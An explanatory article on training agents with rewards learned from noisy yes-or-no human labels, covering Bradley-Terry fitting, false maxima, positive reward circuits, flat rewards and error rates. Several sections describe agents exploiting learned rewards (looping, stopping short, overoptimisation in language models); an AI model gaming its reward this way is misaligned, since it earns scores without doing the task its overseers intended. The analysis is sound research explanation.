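# Training agents on a reward learned from noisy yes-or-no human labels: why they stall and what has been tried

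## How an agent learns from yes-or-no human answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. As the program acts, it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earned high rewards. Usually an engineer writes the function that computes the reward, but it can also be fitted to people's answers to two-option questions about what the program did, such as "which of these is closer to the goal?" This works well enough that roboticists and chatbot makers both use it. In a typical failure, many of the answers are wrong and the program settles on behaviour that earns a high reward without ever finishing the task.

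Take a robot arm that must open a kitchen cabinet. The learning program is the agent. At each step it receives a description of the situation, the state: where the gripper is, how it is turned, how far each door stands open. It picks an action, such as moving the gripper slightly to the left, and the kitchen responds with a new state. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers inside it so that the total reward goes up. Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, the agent maximises

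$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now, and opening the cabinet soon beats opening it eventually.

A new agent moves more or less at random. It cannot learn that pulling the handle leads to reward until it has pulled the handle at least once, so it has to explore, meaning it tries actions whose results it does not know. The obvious reward, 1 if the cabinet is open and 0 otherwise, is correct but can give the agent nothing to learn from, because the arm may make thousands of attempts and get a zero for every one.

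So engineers add hints to the reward. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes one such reward for a simulated kitchen, where a seven-jointed arm had to open a sliding cabinet, then a microwave, then a hinged cabinet. While the sliding cabinet is shut, the arm loses points for its distance from that cabinet and for the door's distance from its target position, and it also receives a fixed penalty twice. Once the sliding cabinet is open, the distances are measured for the microwave instead, and the penalty applies once. Once the microwave is open too, they are measured for the hinged cabinet, and there is no fixed penalty. When the researchers trained a standard learning algorithm with hand-written rewards of this sort on six tasks, it did very poorly on most of them, which they attributed to not having tuned the rewards further. Pulkit Agrawal, whose MIT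 laboratory took part in the work, said in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* (November 2023) that leaving reward design to experts does not scale to many different tasks.

### Two kinds of answer

Someone who can't write those three cases can still look at two photographs and pick the kitchen that is closer to done. This answer is a binary label, a human judgement with two options. Binary labels come in two forms.

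The first is a comparison, in which a person sees two states or two short clips and picks the better one. In an example from MIT News, one photo shows that the robot has opened the cabinet, the other shows that it has opened the microwave, and the correct choice is the cabinet.

In the other form, a person judges a single behaviour as good or bad, either once at the end of an attempt or repeatedly while the agent acts. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, uses repeated judgements. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), TAMER records the trainer's reaction to an action as −1, 0 or 1, fits a model to those reactions, and has the agent take the action that the model predicts the trainer will rate highest.

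Adding up such verdicts over an attempt, as if they were ordinary rewards, is a mistake. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that the trainer already has the long-term effect of the behaviour in mind. A "good" for reaching towards the handle is praise for the open door that should follow. If the agent sums these verdicts, it could collect more by reaching for the handle repeatedly than by opening the door and ending the attempt. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one repair, a method called COACH, which treats the feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than what the policy would otherwise do.

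Comparisons avoid some of this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robot tasks, a reward fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the true reward totals, probably because the totals vary so much in scale that they are hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

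Yes-or-no labels are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average question. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Torne and colleagues recruited 109 non-experts in 13 countries. Each read a paragraph of instructions and could answer 30 comparisons in about two minutes on a phone, with an "I don't know" button for the hard ones.

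The quality of the labels this money buys is less clear, because non-experts make mistakes and some questions have no good answer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of two attempts, one faster and the other safer. Two careful people can choose differently, and at least one of their labels will look like an error.

### From answers to a score

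The function fitted to the labels is the learned reward. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. Each state gets a score $r$, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

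The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the learned reward gives 3.0 to a photo of the cabinet half open and 0.8 to a photo of it shut. The difference is 2.2, so the model predicts that $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or about 90%, of people will pick the half-open cabinet.

The cross-entropy loss measures how bad a prediction was. For one label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. The loss is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11, if the person picks the half-open cabinet, and $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, if they pick the shut one. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss over all labels.

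Each label pushes the score difference up or down with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to that answer. In the example, the expected click has strength 0.1 and the unexpected click has strength 0.9 in the opposite direction, so one wrong click on a pair the model had right cancels nine correct ones. The pushes balance when nine in ten answers favour the half-open cabinet, at a score difference of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. The fitted difference therefore measures how reliably people agree, which need not match how much better one state is. If a tenth of the clicks on an obvious pair are slips, the difference settles near 2.2 however obvious the pair is.

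Christiano and colleagues changed this in two ways. First, their raters compared clips of one to two seconds, so each side's score is the sum of the learned reward over the steps of the clip, and the reward has to be fitted to many clips to determine which moments mattered. Second, they assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. The predicted probability becomes $0.9P + 0.05$. For a difference of 2.2, it is now 0.86 instead of 0.90, and it never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference. This limit prevents a single mistake from producing an enormous loss, but the formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair.

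### The training loop

Fitting a reward once and then training on it is the simple version. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side instead:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of the learned reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who says which is better.
3. The system refits the learned reward to all the answers so far, and the policy carries on with the new version.

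They used an ensemble of reward models, usually three, and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This did not always help, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

The full loop worked in simulated tasks where the experimenters knew the true reward, the score that expresses the task correctly. They hid this reward from the agent and used it to evaluate the result. With 700 human labels per task, the agents came close to ones trained on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human labels, agents did better than ordinary training on Enduro, a racing game, but failed on the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no existing reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

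Collecting labels throughout training matters a good deal because the policy, as it changes, reaches states that no one has judged, where the learned reward is unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. Every label in that test was correct because it came from the game's own score, so a learned reward can hold an agent back even without human error.

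### Stuck, or scoring too well

Human error makes this worse. Marcel Torne, the lead author of the kitchen experiments, told MIT News that with noisy answers, "the agent would take the reward function too seriously." The learned reward is the algorithm's only definition of the task, so it optimizes for the errors in it too. If enough people click on the open microwave by mistake, states with an open microwave may score higher than all nearby states. An arm that has opened the microwave then loses points whichever way it moves, so it stays put and leaves the cabinet shut.

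Training stalls when it settles, or stops making progress, on behaviour that does not reach the goal. This differs from overoptimisation, in which the agent keeps getting better at earning the learned reward, and that improvement makes the true reward fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the second effect in language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of a human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and they fitted smaller reward models to those labels. As they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The labels contained no noise, so overoptimisation, like the endless volley in Pong, does not depend on careless labellers.

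A flawed reward is not always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere. It gives every answer the wrong value but still ranks them all correctly, so picking the best of many answers by that score does no harm. Errors matter when they are large for the behaviour that training pushes towards.

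Outside simulation, nobody can plot the true reward, so an operator can mistake overoptimisation for success because the only curve available, the learned reward, is rising. A stall is easier to notice because the agent visibly fails at the task. In the kitchen, for example, the cabinet stays shut.

Most of the evidence on stalls comes from robots and simulated control, and most of the evidence on overoptimisation comes from language models. Their different starting points are probably part of the reason. Gao and colleagues' language models had already learned from human demonstrations before they were trained on a reward, so their first answers were decent and could get worse. A robot arm that starts with random motion first has to find the cabinet. Even within robotics, there is less evidence on stalls than there appears to be. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of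 simulated walking and manipulation tasks, found that two leading methods often performed poorly when simulated teachers gave wrong labels, but a robot can score poorly because it walks badly, even if it isn't stuck.

Engineers can intervene in three ways. They can improve the labels, either by collecting better ones or by finding the bad ones and removing or correcting them before they affect the reward. They can accept that the learned reward is partly wrong and limit how strongly they optimise the policy for it. They can also change what the labels are used for. Torne and colleagues did this with Human Guided Exploration, a method that uses the comparisons only to decide where the robot explores next and trains the policy on what the robot actually reached.

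## How an agent can follow a learned reward and miss the goal

Two agents can stop in the same place for different reasons, and a repair that frees one may do nothing for the other. A corridor with seven positions is enough to show this. The agent starts at position 0 and the goal is position 6. On each step the agent moves one position left, moves one position right, or stays where it is. Someone has asked people which of two positions is closer to the goal and fitted a learned reward to their answers, with this result:

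| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |

On each step the agent receives the score of the position where it ends up. The scores rise towards the goal except around position 3, which scores 3.5 while its neighbours score 2 and 2.5. This makes position 3 a false maximum, a position that outscores those near it but isn't the goal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the one-point gap between positions 3 and 4 means the model predicts that 73% of people would call position 3 closer to the goal. Enough wrong answers about that pair would produce the gap. Too few answers about it could also produce the gap, because the model would then infer the scores from answers about other positions.

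The goal still has the highest score in the corridor, so the agent would choose correctly if it only had to pick one position from a list. But it has to walk to the goal, and it must pass through positions 4 and 5 on the way.

### When stopping short earns more

Take a discount factor of 0.5, so that each step of delay halves what a reward is worth, and put the agent at position 3. If it stays there forever, it collects

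$$3.5 + 0.5 \cdot 3.5 + 0.25 \cdot 3.5 + \dots = 7$$

If it walks to the goal and stays there, it collects 2.5, then 3, then 5 on every later step:

$$2.5 + 0.5 \cdot 3 + 0.25 \cdot 5 + 0.125 \cdot 5 + \dots = 6.5$$

Staying earns half a point more. Longer training or a larger network can't change this, because the agent has already found the behaviour that earns the most. Even a planner that had every score in advance and computed the best route exactly would stop at position 3.

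The discount factor matters as much as the false maximum here. Compared with staying, the walk loses 1 point on the first step and 0.5 on the second, then gains 1.5 on every step after that. The early losses outweigh the later gains when the discount factor is below about 0.59. At 0.9, the walk is better, with a discounted total of 45.7 against 35 for staying. Raising the discount factor can therefore sometimes fix this kind of stall without changing the labels. This works only if the goal has the highest score. If position 3 scored 5.1, staying there would be better at any discount factor.

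Whether an agent gets stuck also depends on where it starts, because the false maximum stops only agents that reach it from the left. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that starts at position 4 earns 8 by going on to the goal and 7 by turning back, so it finishes the task.

The agent reaches the goal at position 6 during training, perhaps many times early on, but its policy still settles on position 3. The total discounted learned reward is lower for a run that reaches the goal than for one that stops short.

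In the corridor, this failure happens only if the learned reward ranks the positions wrongly. If the scores rose with every step towards the goal, an agent walking right would collect more reward than one standing still, whatever the discount factor. Wrong labels are the obvious cause of a wrong ranking, but missing labels can also cause one, as they did for Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent.

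### When the agent never gets far enough to find out

At a discount factor of 0.9, a perfect planner walks to the goal, but a learning agent may stay at position 3 because it has to visit a position to learn its value.

Suppose the agent has settled at position 3 and improves only by trying small changes. Taking one step right and going straight back gives a total of 34, compared with 35 for staying. Taking two steps right and going back gives about 32.7. Every change that falls short of position 6 lowers the total, and the agent collects no score above 3.5 until it has taken three steps right.

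Many algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. Suppose one action in ten is random, and left, right and staying are equally likely. The agent then takes a random step right about once in 30 steps. At positions 4 and 5 the policy otherwise turns back towards position 3, so the agent needs three such steps in a row, which happens about once in 27,000 tries. Each further position between the false maximum and the goal makes this 30 times rarer. A robot arm that has opened the microwave may be hundreds of small movements away from the cabinet, so it is much less likely to get there by accident.

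Torne and colleagues write that policies trained on rewards from noisy feedback often end up "trapped in local optima", which describes the corridor at either discount factor. They also point out that a reward function determines both which behaviour is best and how the agent explores. At a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor's reward makes the right behaviour best but guides exploration badly, so better exploration solves the problem. At 0.5, the reward makes the wrong behaviour best, and better exploration would only confirm that position 3 gives more reward.

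A record with few or no visits to position 6 is a sign of this problem. Repeated training runs may also end differently, because an agent that happens to reach the goal early can settle there. If someone puts the agent next to the goal for a few attempts, it may start going there by itself.

Exploration can also fail without label errors, for example when the agent gets a plain reward of 1 for an open cabinet and 0 otherwise. A false maximum makes exploration harder because the agent is rewarded for going back there.

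### When finishing costs reward

In both calculations the agent could stand on the goal and collect 5 points forever. In many tasks it can't, because reaching the goal ends the attempt. Once the cabinet is open, the kitchen resets and the next attempt begins. If position 6 ends the attempt, the agent collects its score once, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the walk from position 3 is worth

$$2.5 + 0.9 \cdot 3 + 0.81 \cdot 5 = 9.25$$

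Staying at position 3 is still worth 35. The goal would need a score of about 37 for walking to it to be worth more than staying, or about 352 at a discount factor of 0.99.

Most of this failure would remain without the false maximum. Suppose the seven positions had scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which rank them perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent at position 5 would earn a total discounted reward of 50 by staying there and 6 by finishing, so it would walk almost to the goal and wait.

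An agent can keep collecting reward without reaching the goal, which Knox and Stone call the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A circuit is any behaviour that returns the agent to where it was, such as walking in a circle or standing still. If the rewards around a circuit add up to more than zero, the agent can gain reward by repeating it until the attempt ends. With no discounting and no time limit, the total grows without bound and eventually exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

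They had reason to expect such circuits, because people give more praise than punishment. In earlier experiments, 46 people had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car, and 45 of them gave more positive than negative reward. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

To test the effect, Knox and Stone reused the recorded feedback of the 19 people who had trained the car, which has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The trainers had pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, so each press was a good-or-bad label. The researchers fitted a reward model to each person's feedback and trained new agents on it with discount factors from 0 to 1, ending each attempt after 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, the agents got the worst possible result with all 19 models, and at 0.99 with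 18 of them. With every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, even though it never reached the top. The researchers watched five of these agents, and each was going round in a loop. The learning curves show that the agents drove well at first, for varying lengths of time, before their performance quickly collapsed.

The original trainers had taught an agent that responded only to immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also considered future reward. To test this, the researchers had 42 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, train an agent live to cross a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person's agent was randomly assigned a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The groups had only seven to ten people each, but a gap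 as large as the one between 0 and 1 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The gap between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been due to chance.

For 35 of the 42 people, the feedback added up to a positive total around at least one circuit. This was true even of half of those who had mostly punished. Some people did adapt. One trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that the agent responded little to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

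*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had 39 people train cartoon dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid, with the start and the house in opposite corners. Each person watched 24 different dogs make one move each and rated each move on a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). The slider gave more information than a yes-or-no label, and the researchers could add up the ratings along any route. They did this for a six-move loop, with three correct steps towards the house and then three steps through the garden back to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20, so a dog that maximised its total reward would keep walking the loop and never enter the house.

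People apparently didn't expect the scolding in the garden to put the dog off. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer account that includes the same experiment, Ho, Cushman and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. They also found a group of 16 people who tended to reward any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. With those rewards, the dog can collect treats by pacing up and down the path, without entering the garden. Their explanation is that people use rewards to communicate. A person gives a treat to show that a step was correct, and expects the dog to work out the intended route from it. A reinforcement learning algorithm instead maximizes the total reward it receives.

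People give less reward as the learner improves, but they cut back slowly. In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. Ho and colleagues found that 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, with an average of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog completed the route perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total was 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero, though Ho and colleagues note that people were still rewarding the individual steps towards the house.

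This can happen even when every label is correct, because each treat correctly rewards a step towards the house.

Knox and Stone's results support using a very low discount factor. At 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so the reward it could accumulate by repeating a circuit does not affect its choice. In the corridor with the perfectly ranked scores, the agent would finish with any discount factor below one sixth. With the original scores it would not, because an agent at position 3 that looks one step ahead compares 3.5 with 2.5 and stays. Lowering the discount factor therefore helps against circuits but hurts against false maxima, so someone who misjudges the cause of a stall can make it worse.

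Another option is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start while the reward kept accumulating. Performance was then generally good at every discount factor below 1. This probably works because the trainers were praising steps, so an agent that repeats the correct route can receive praise on every step, and no detour gives more reward. The change would not fix the corridor example, where a full round of six steps gives 17 points, or about 2.8 per step, while standing at position 3 gives 3.5 per step. Knox and Stone also found that the problem with positive reward returned when the agent updated its estimates mostly for situations close to its current one, as many standard algorithms do.

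Learning from comparisons has a version of this problem that more labels can't fix. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score fits the labels equally well. This shift doesn't change which behaviour is best if the agent can stay at the goal forever, but if reaching the goal ends the attempt, it can change whether the agent finishes. In the corridor, subtracting 6 from every score makes staying at position 3 worth −25 at a discount factor of 0.9, and walking to the goal worth about −7, so the agent now heads for the goal.

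Knox and Stone ruled out making every reward negative as a fix because it assumes that the task is about reaching a goal, and they wanted a method that works without that assumption. If an attempt can also end in failure, for instance because a robot falls over, an agent that loses points on every step may learn to fall over quickly.

An agent with this problem hovers or circles, often near the goal, until time runs out. Its learned reward per attempt rises while its success rate falls, so it is both overoptimising and stalling. This happened to the mountain car agents, which drove well at first, then found the loop and stayed in it.

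### When the reward is correct but nearly flat

An agent can also make almost no progress on a reward that ranks everything correctly and has no trap. Suppose the corridor's scores were 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 6. An agent wandering between positions 0 and 3 would earn nearly the same whatever it did, and the large jump in score at the goal wouldn't help it until it got there.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models, where the policy is the language model itself, writing answers to prompts. Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. To measure that, Razin and colleagues use reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score over the answers that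 the current policy produces. A large score gap between two answers that the policy almost never writes therefore adds almost nothing to the variance.

A policy with only two possible answers shows why variance affects the speed of learning. Let the policy give answer A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where training adjusts the number $\theta$, and let A score $d$ points more than B. The average reward then changes with $\theta$ at the rate

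$$p(1-p)\,d$$

and the reward variance is $p(1-p)\,d^2$. With $p = 0.5$ and a gap of 1 point, the slope is 0.25. With a gap of 0.01 it is 0.0025, so each training step moves the policy a hundredth as far in the right direction.

For full language models, Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on the time it takes to raise the reward by a given amount. The limit grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

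$$\text{variance}^{-1/3}$$

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. It applies to the learned reward and the true reward alike. A shallow slope at the start wouldn't prove this by itself, since the slope could steepen soon afterwards. The proof rules that out by showing that low variance also limits how fast the slope can change.

Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained the language model on several learned rewards, all rescaled to the same range. They made one by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Another correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers, but had a variance of 0.630. Training on the perfectly accurate reward raised the true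 reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. Early in training, a less accurate reward could even work better than the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.256.

Accuracy still matters. In longer training, the gains from the inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. After one pass through the training prompts, variance alone correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The importance of accuracy also depends on how the reward model is used. When a system only picks the highest-scoring of several answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

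Variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward, so a reward that works well for training one language model can be nearly flat for another. In the two-answer formula, the slope also shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 25 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. An agent in the corridor that stays at position 3 on 99 steps out of 100 has this problem as well as poor exploration, because training barely responds to the rare steps when it does something else. Razin and colleagues note that earlier work showed such slowdowns in several reinforcement learning environments, but that language models rarely become so fixed in their choices.

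The experiments cover only language models, and some of the theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. It is still an open question how often a flat reward is the cause when a robot's training stalls.

The learned reward rises slowly during training without levelling off, and different attempts get almost identical scores. Longer training can still help because the agent hasn't settled anywhere, whereas it can't help an agent that already earns more by stopping at position 3. This problem can also occur without label errors, since the slow reward in the experiment ranked every pair correctly.

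## How often labels are wrong and what the errors do to the reward

Outside simulation, researchers can't count the wrong labels because they don't know the right ones, so they measure how often several people agree on the same question. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between people comparing language-model answers at 60–75%, based on three earlier studies. To imitate this level of disagreement, they made 25% of their simulated labels wrong.

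Disagreement and error are different numbers, though. If two people each make mistakes at a rate $e$, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

75% agreement then means an error rate of about 15%, and 60% agreement means about 28%, so an error rate of 25% is towards the pessimistic end. The calculation underestimates the error rate if people tend to make the same mistakes, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which proposes a method for learning from noisy comparisons, also treats 25% disagreement as realistic for reinforcement learning from comparisons in general, but the studies it cites for this are about language models.

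Human labels can be checked directly in simulated tasks, because these tasks come with a true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in two datasets of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, from the Adroit group of tasks. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other.

Someone who clicks at random is wrong half the time on average, so carelessness alone could produce an error rate above 50% only by chance. The pen labels cover only 100 pairs of clips, and random labels would contradict the true reward on at least 55 of them about 18% of the time, and on at least 60 about 3% of the time. The pen labels therefore carry almost no information about the true reward, or possibly a little in the wrong direction.

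Yang and colleagues concluded that label quality was the main limit on their method in these tasks. As evidence, they showed that a simulated four-legged robot performed worse as the random noise added to its labels approached 50%. That test doesn't cover people who consistently disagree with the true reward. The pen results are also hard to interpret, because two methods scored above 70 on both datasets while a third scored below 15 on the same labels. For the pen tasks, Yang and colleagues added a component that imitates the recorded behaviour, so the labels may have contributed little to their good scores.

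### Mistakes and different questions

Some labels are mistakes, probably most often because the two options are nearly equal, as when two photos show the cabinet door open by almost the same amount. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated such mistakes by adding noise to the true reward before comparing clips, so most of the wrong labels fell on clips with similar rewards. A photo can also fail to show a detail that matters, such as whether the gripper is holding the handle or only touching it.

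Short clips are hard to judge because they may end before the result of an action is visible. Christiano and colleagues suggested this as a reason for their agent's failure on Qbert. People may remember mostly the end of a longer clip. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. A robot that stumbles early but finishes well would then look good.

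People can also misunderstand the task. A labeler who missed the instruction to open the cabinet before the microwave will choose the open microwave every time, even when labeling carefully.

Other labels contradict the true reward without being mistakes. A person who watches a whole clip knows what happened earlier in it, but a learned reward that scores one state at a time doesn't use that history. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) studies tasks where the right score depends on past events that the current state doesn't record. Suppose the arm slams the cabinet door in one clip and moves it gently to the same place in another. A viewer who prefers the gentle clip is right, but a score based only on the door's final position can't reproduce that choice.

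People also want different things. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who each judge a robot's gait by a weighted average of three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and regular steps, and call it good if the average is above 0.5. If a gait scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.2 for posture, a user who puts 80% of the weight on efficiency and 20% on posture gets 0.76 and answers "good". A user with those weights swapped gets 0.34 and answers "bad". When a single reward is fitted to both users, one of their answers has to count as an error.

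Kim and colleagues sorted 30 such users into groups with similar preferences and trained one policy per group. With three or five groups, the users were more satisfied on average than with one policy for everyone. They were also more satisfied than with a separate policy for each user, because 50 or 100 labels per person were too few to fit a reward reliably. The users were all computer programs built on this weighted average, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement between real people has this form.

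### What random errors do when labels are plentiful

Uniform noise, where every label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed, is the easiest kind to analyse. Suppose a share $p$ of careful people would prefer the half-open cabinet to the shut one. The recorded answers favour it when a careful answer for it survives or a careful answer against it gets reversed:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

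With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.25$, the recorded share is 0.70. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a score difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, where clean labels would have given 2.20.

Large differences shrink more than small ones. A difference of 0.2 becomes 0.1, while a difference of 5 becomes 1.08. No difference can exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, after shrinking, because even a unanimous preference shows up as 75%.

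As long as $e$ is below one half, the better of two states still wins most of their comparisons. If people compare each state on the path to the goal with its neighbours, and the number of labels is unlimited, uniform noise makes the reward flatter but doesn't move any of its maxima. A flatter reward can slow training, but the engineer can undo most of that by multiplying all the scores by a constant.

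There is an exception when people compare only some of the pairs. Suppose states A, B, M and C have true scores of 4.2, 4.0, 2 and 0, and people compare only A with C, B with M, and M with C. At 25% noise, A's fitted score is 1.06 above C's. B ends up 0.80 above M, and M 0.80 above C, so B is 1.60 above C. B therefore outscores A by about half a point, however many labels people give, because the noise shrinks the single large gap more than the two medium ones. This can't happen if people compare all pairs equally often, because the fitted scores then rank the states by how often they win.

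Christiano and colleagues corrected for 10% of answers being random. Half of those answers are correct by chance, so their correction is the formula above with $e = 0.05$. It also removes this distortion if the assumed noise rate is right.

### What they do when labels are scarce

Noise makes each label worth less. For two closely matched states, it moves the recorded share towards one half by the factor $1-2e$, while the random scatter in that share falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Finding out which state is ahead therefore takes about

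$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many labels as it would without noise. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

The Atari results of Christiano and colleagues fit a modest error rate. On most games, human labels did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of labels computed from the game's score. They often did about as well as 40% fewer computed labels. By the formula, labels with 10% noise would be as useful as 36% fewer clean labels. The match may be a coincidence, since the researchers also suspected that contractors judged by different standards and worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels in a few parts of the game.

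With one label per pair and 25% noise, a quarter of clear-cut pairs end up in the wrong order. Asking five people and taking the majority cuts this to 10.4%, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong. Eleven people bring it down to 3.4%.

These errors add up along the path to a goal. If a path has seven states, like the corridor, and each of the six neighbouring pairs gets one label, all six pairs come out in the right order only 18% of the time. In the other 82%, at least one state scores higher than the next, and the first such state is a false maximum because the scores rise up to it and then drop. With five votes per pair, 48% of such paths still have a false maximum. On a path of 100 states, five votes per pair would leave about ten pairs in the wrong order.

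A real reward model does better than this because it fits one function to all the states. An answer about one photo of a half-open door also affects the scores of similar photos, so independent errors on similar pairs partly cancel out. But people are most likely to mislabel pairs of neighbouring states, because they look alike. An average error rate of 25% could mean almost no errors on obvious pairs and close to 50% on the neighbouring pairs that determine whether the reward has a false maximum.

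Extra votes help only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the instructions leave out the order of the tasks, so 60% of people wrongly choose the open microwave over the open cabinet. A majority vote of five people is then wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 75% of the time. With unlimited labels, the model would score the open microwave 0.41 points above the open cabinet.

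### Simulated teachers

To test a method against label errors, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they mostly simulate the person giving the labels. Many use the simulated teachers that Lee and colleagues published with B-Pref. Each teacher adds up the true reward in each of two clips and compares the totals. The perfect teacher, called Oracle, always picks the clip with the higher total, and each of the others has a single flaw. Kim and colleagues adapted the five flawed teachers to good-or-bad labels, with a milder and a stronger version of each.

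| Teacher | Comparing two clips (Lee and colleagues) | Judging one clip as good or bad (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Errs more often the closer the totals are | Errs more often the closer the score is to the 0.5 threshold |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers | Reverses 10% or 20% of answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | Drops 10% or 25% of labels at random |
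| Equal | Calls it a tie if the totals are close | Gives a half-good label within 0.1 or 0.2 of the threshold |
| Myopic | Counts each step 0.9 times as much as the next | Counts each step 0.9 or 0.85 times as much as the next |

The Mistake teacher produces uniform noise, because it is as likely to mislabel an obvious pair as a close one. The Stochastic teacher makes more errors on close pairs. It picks the better clip 90% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 2.2, and 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

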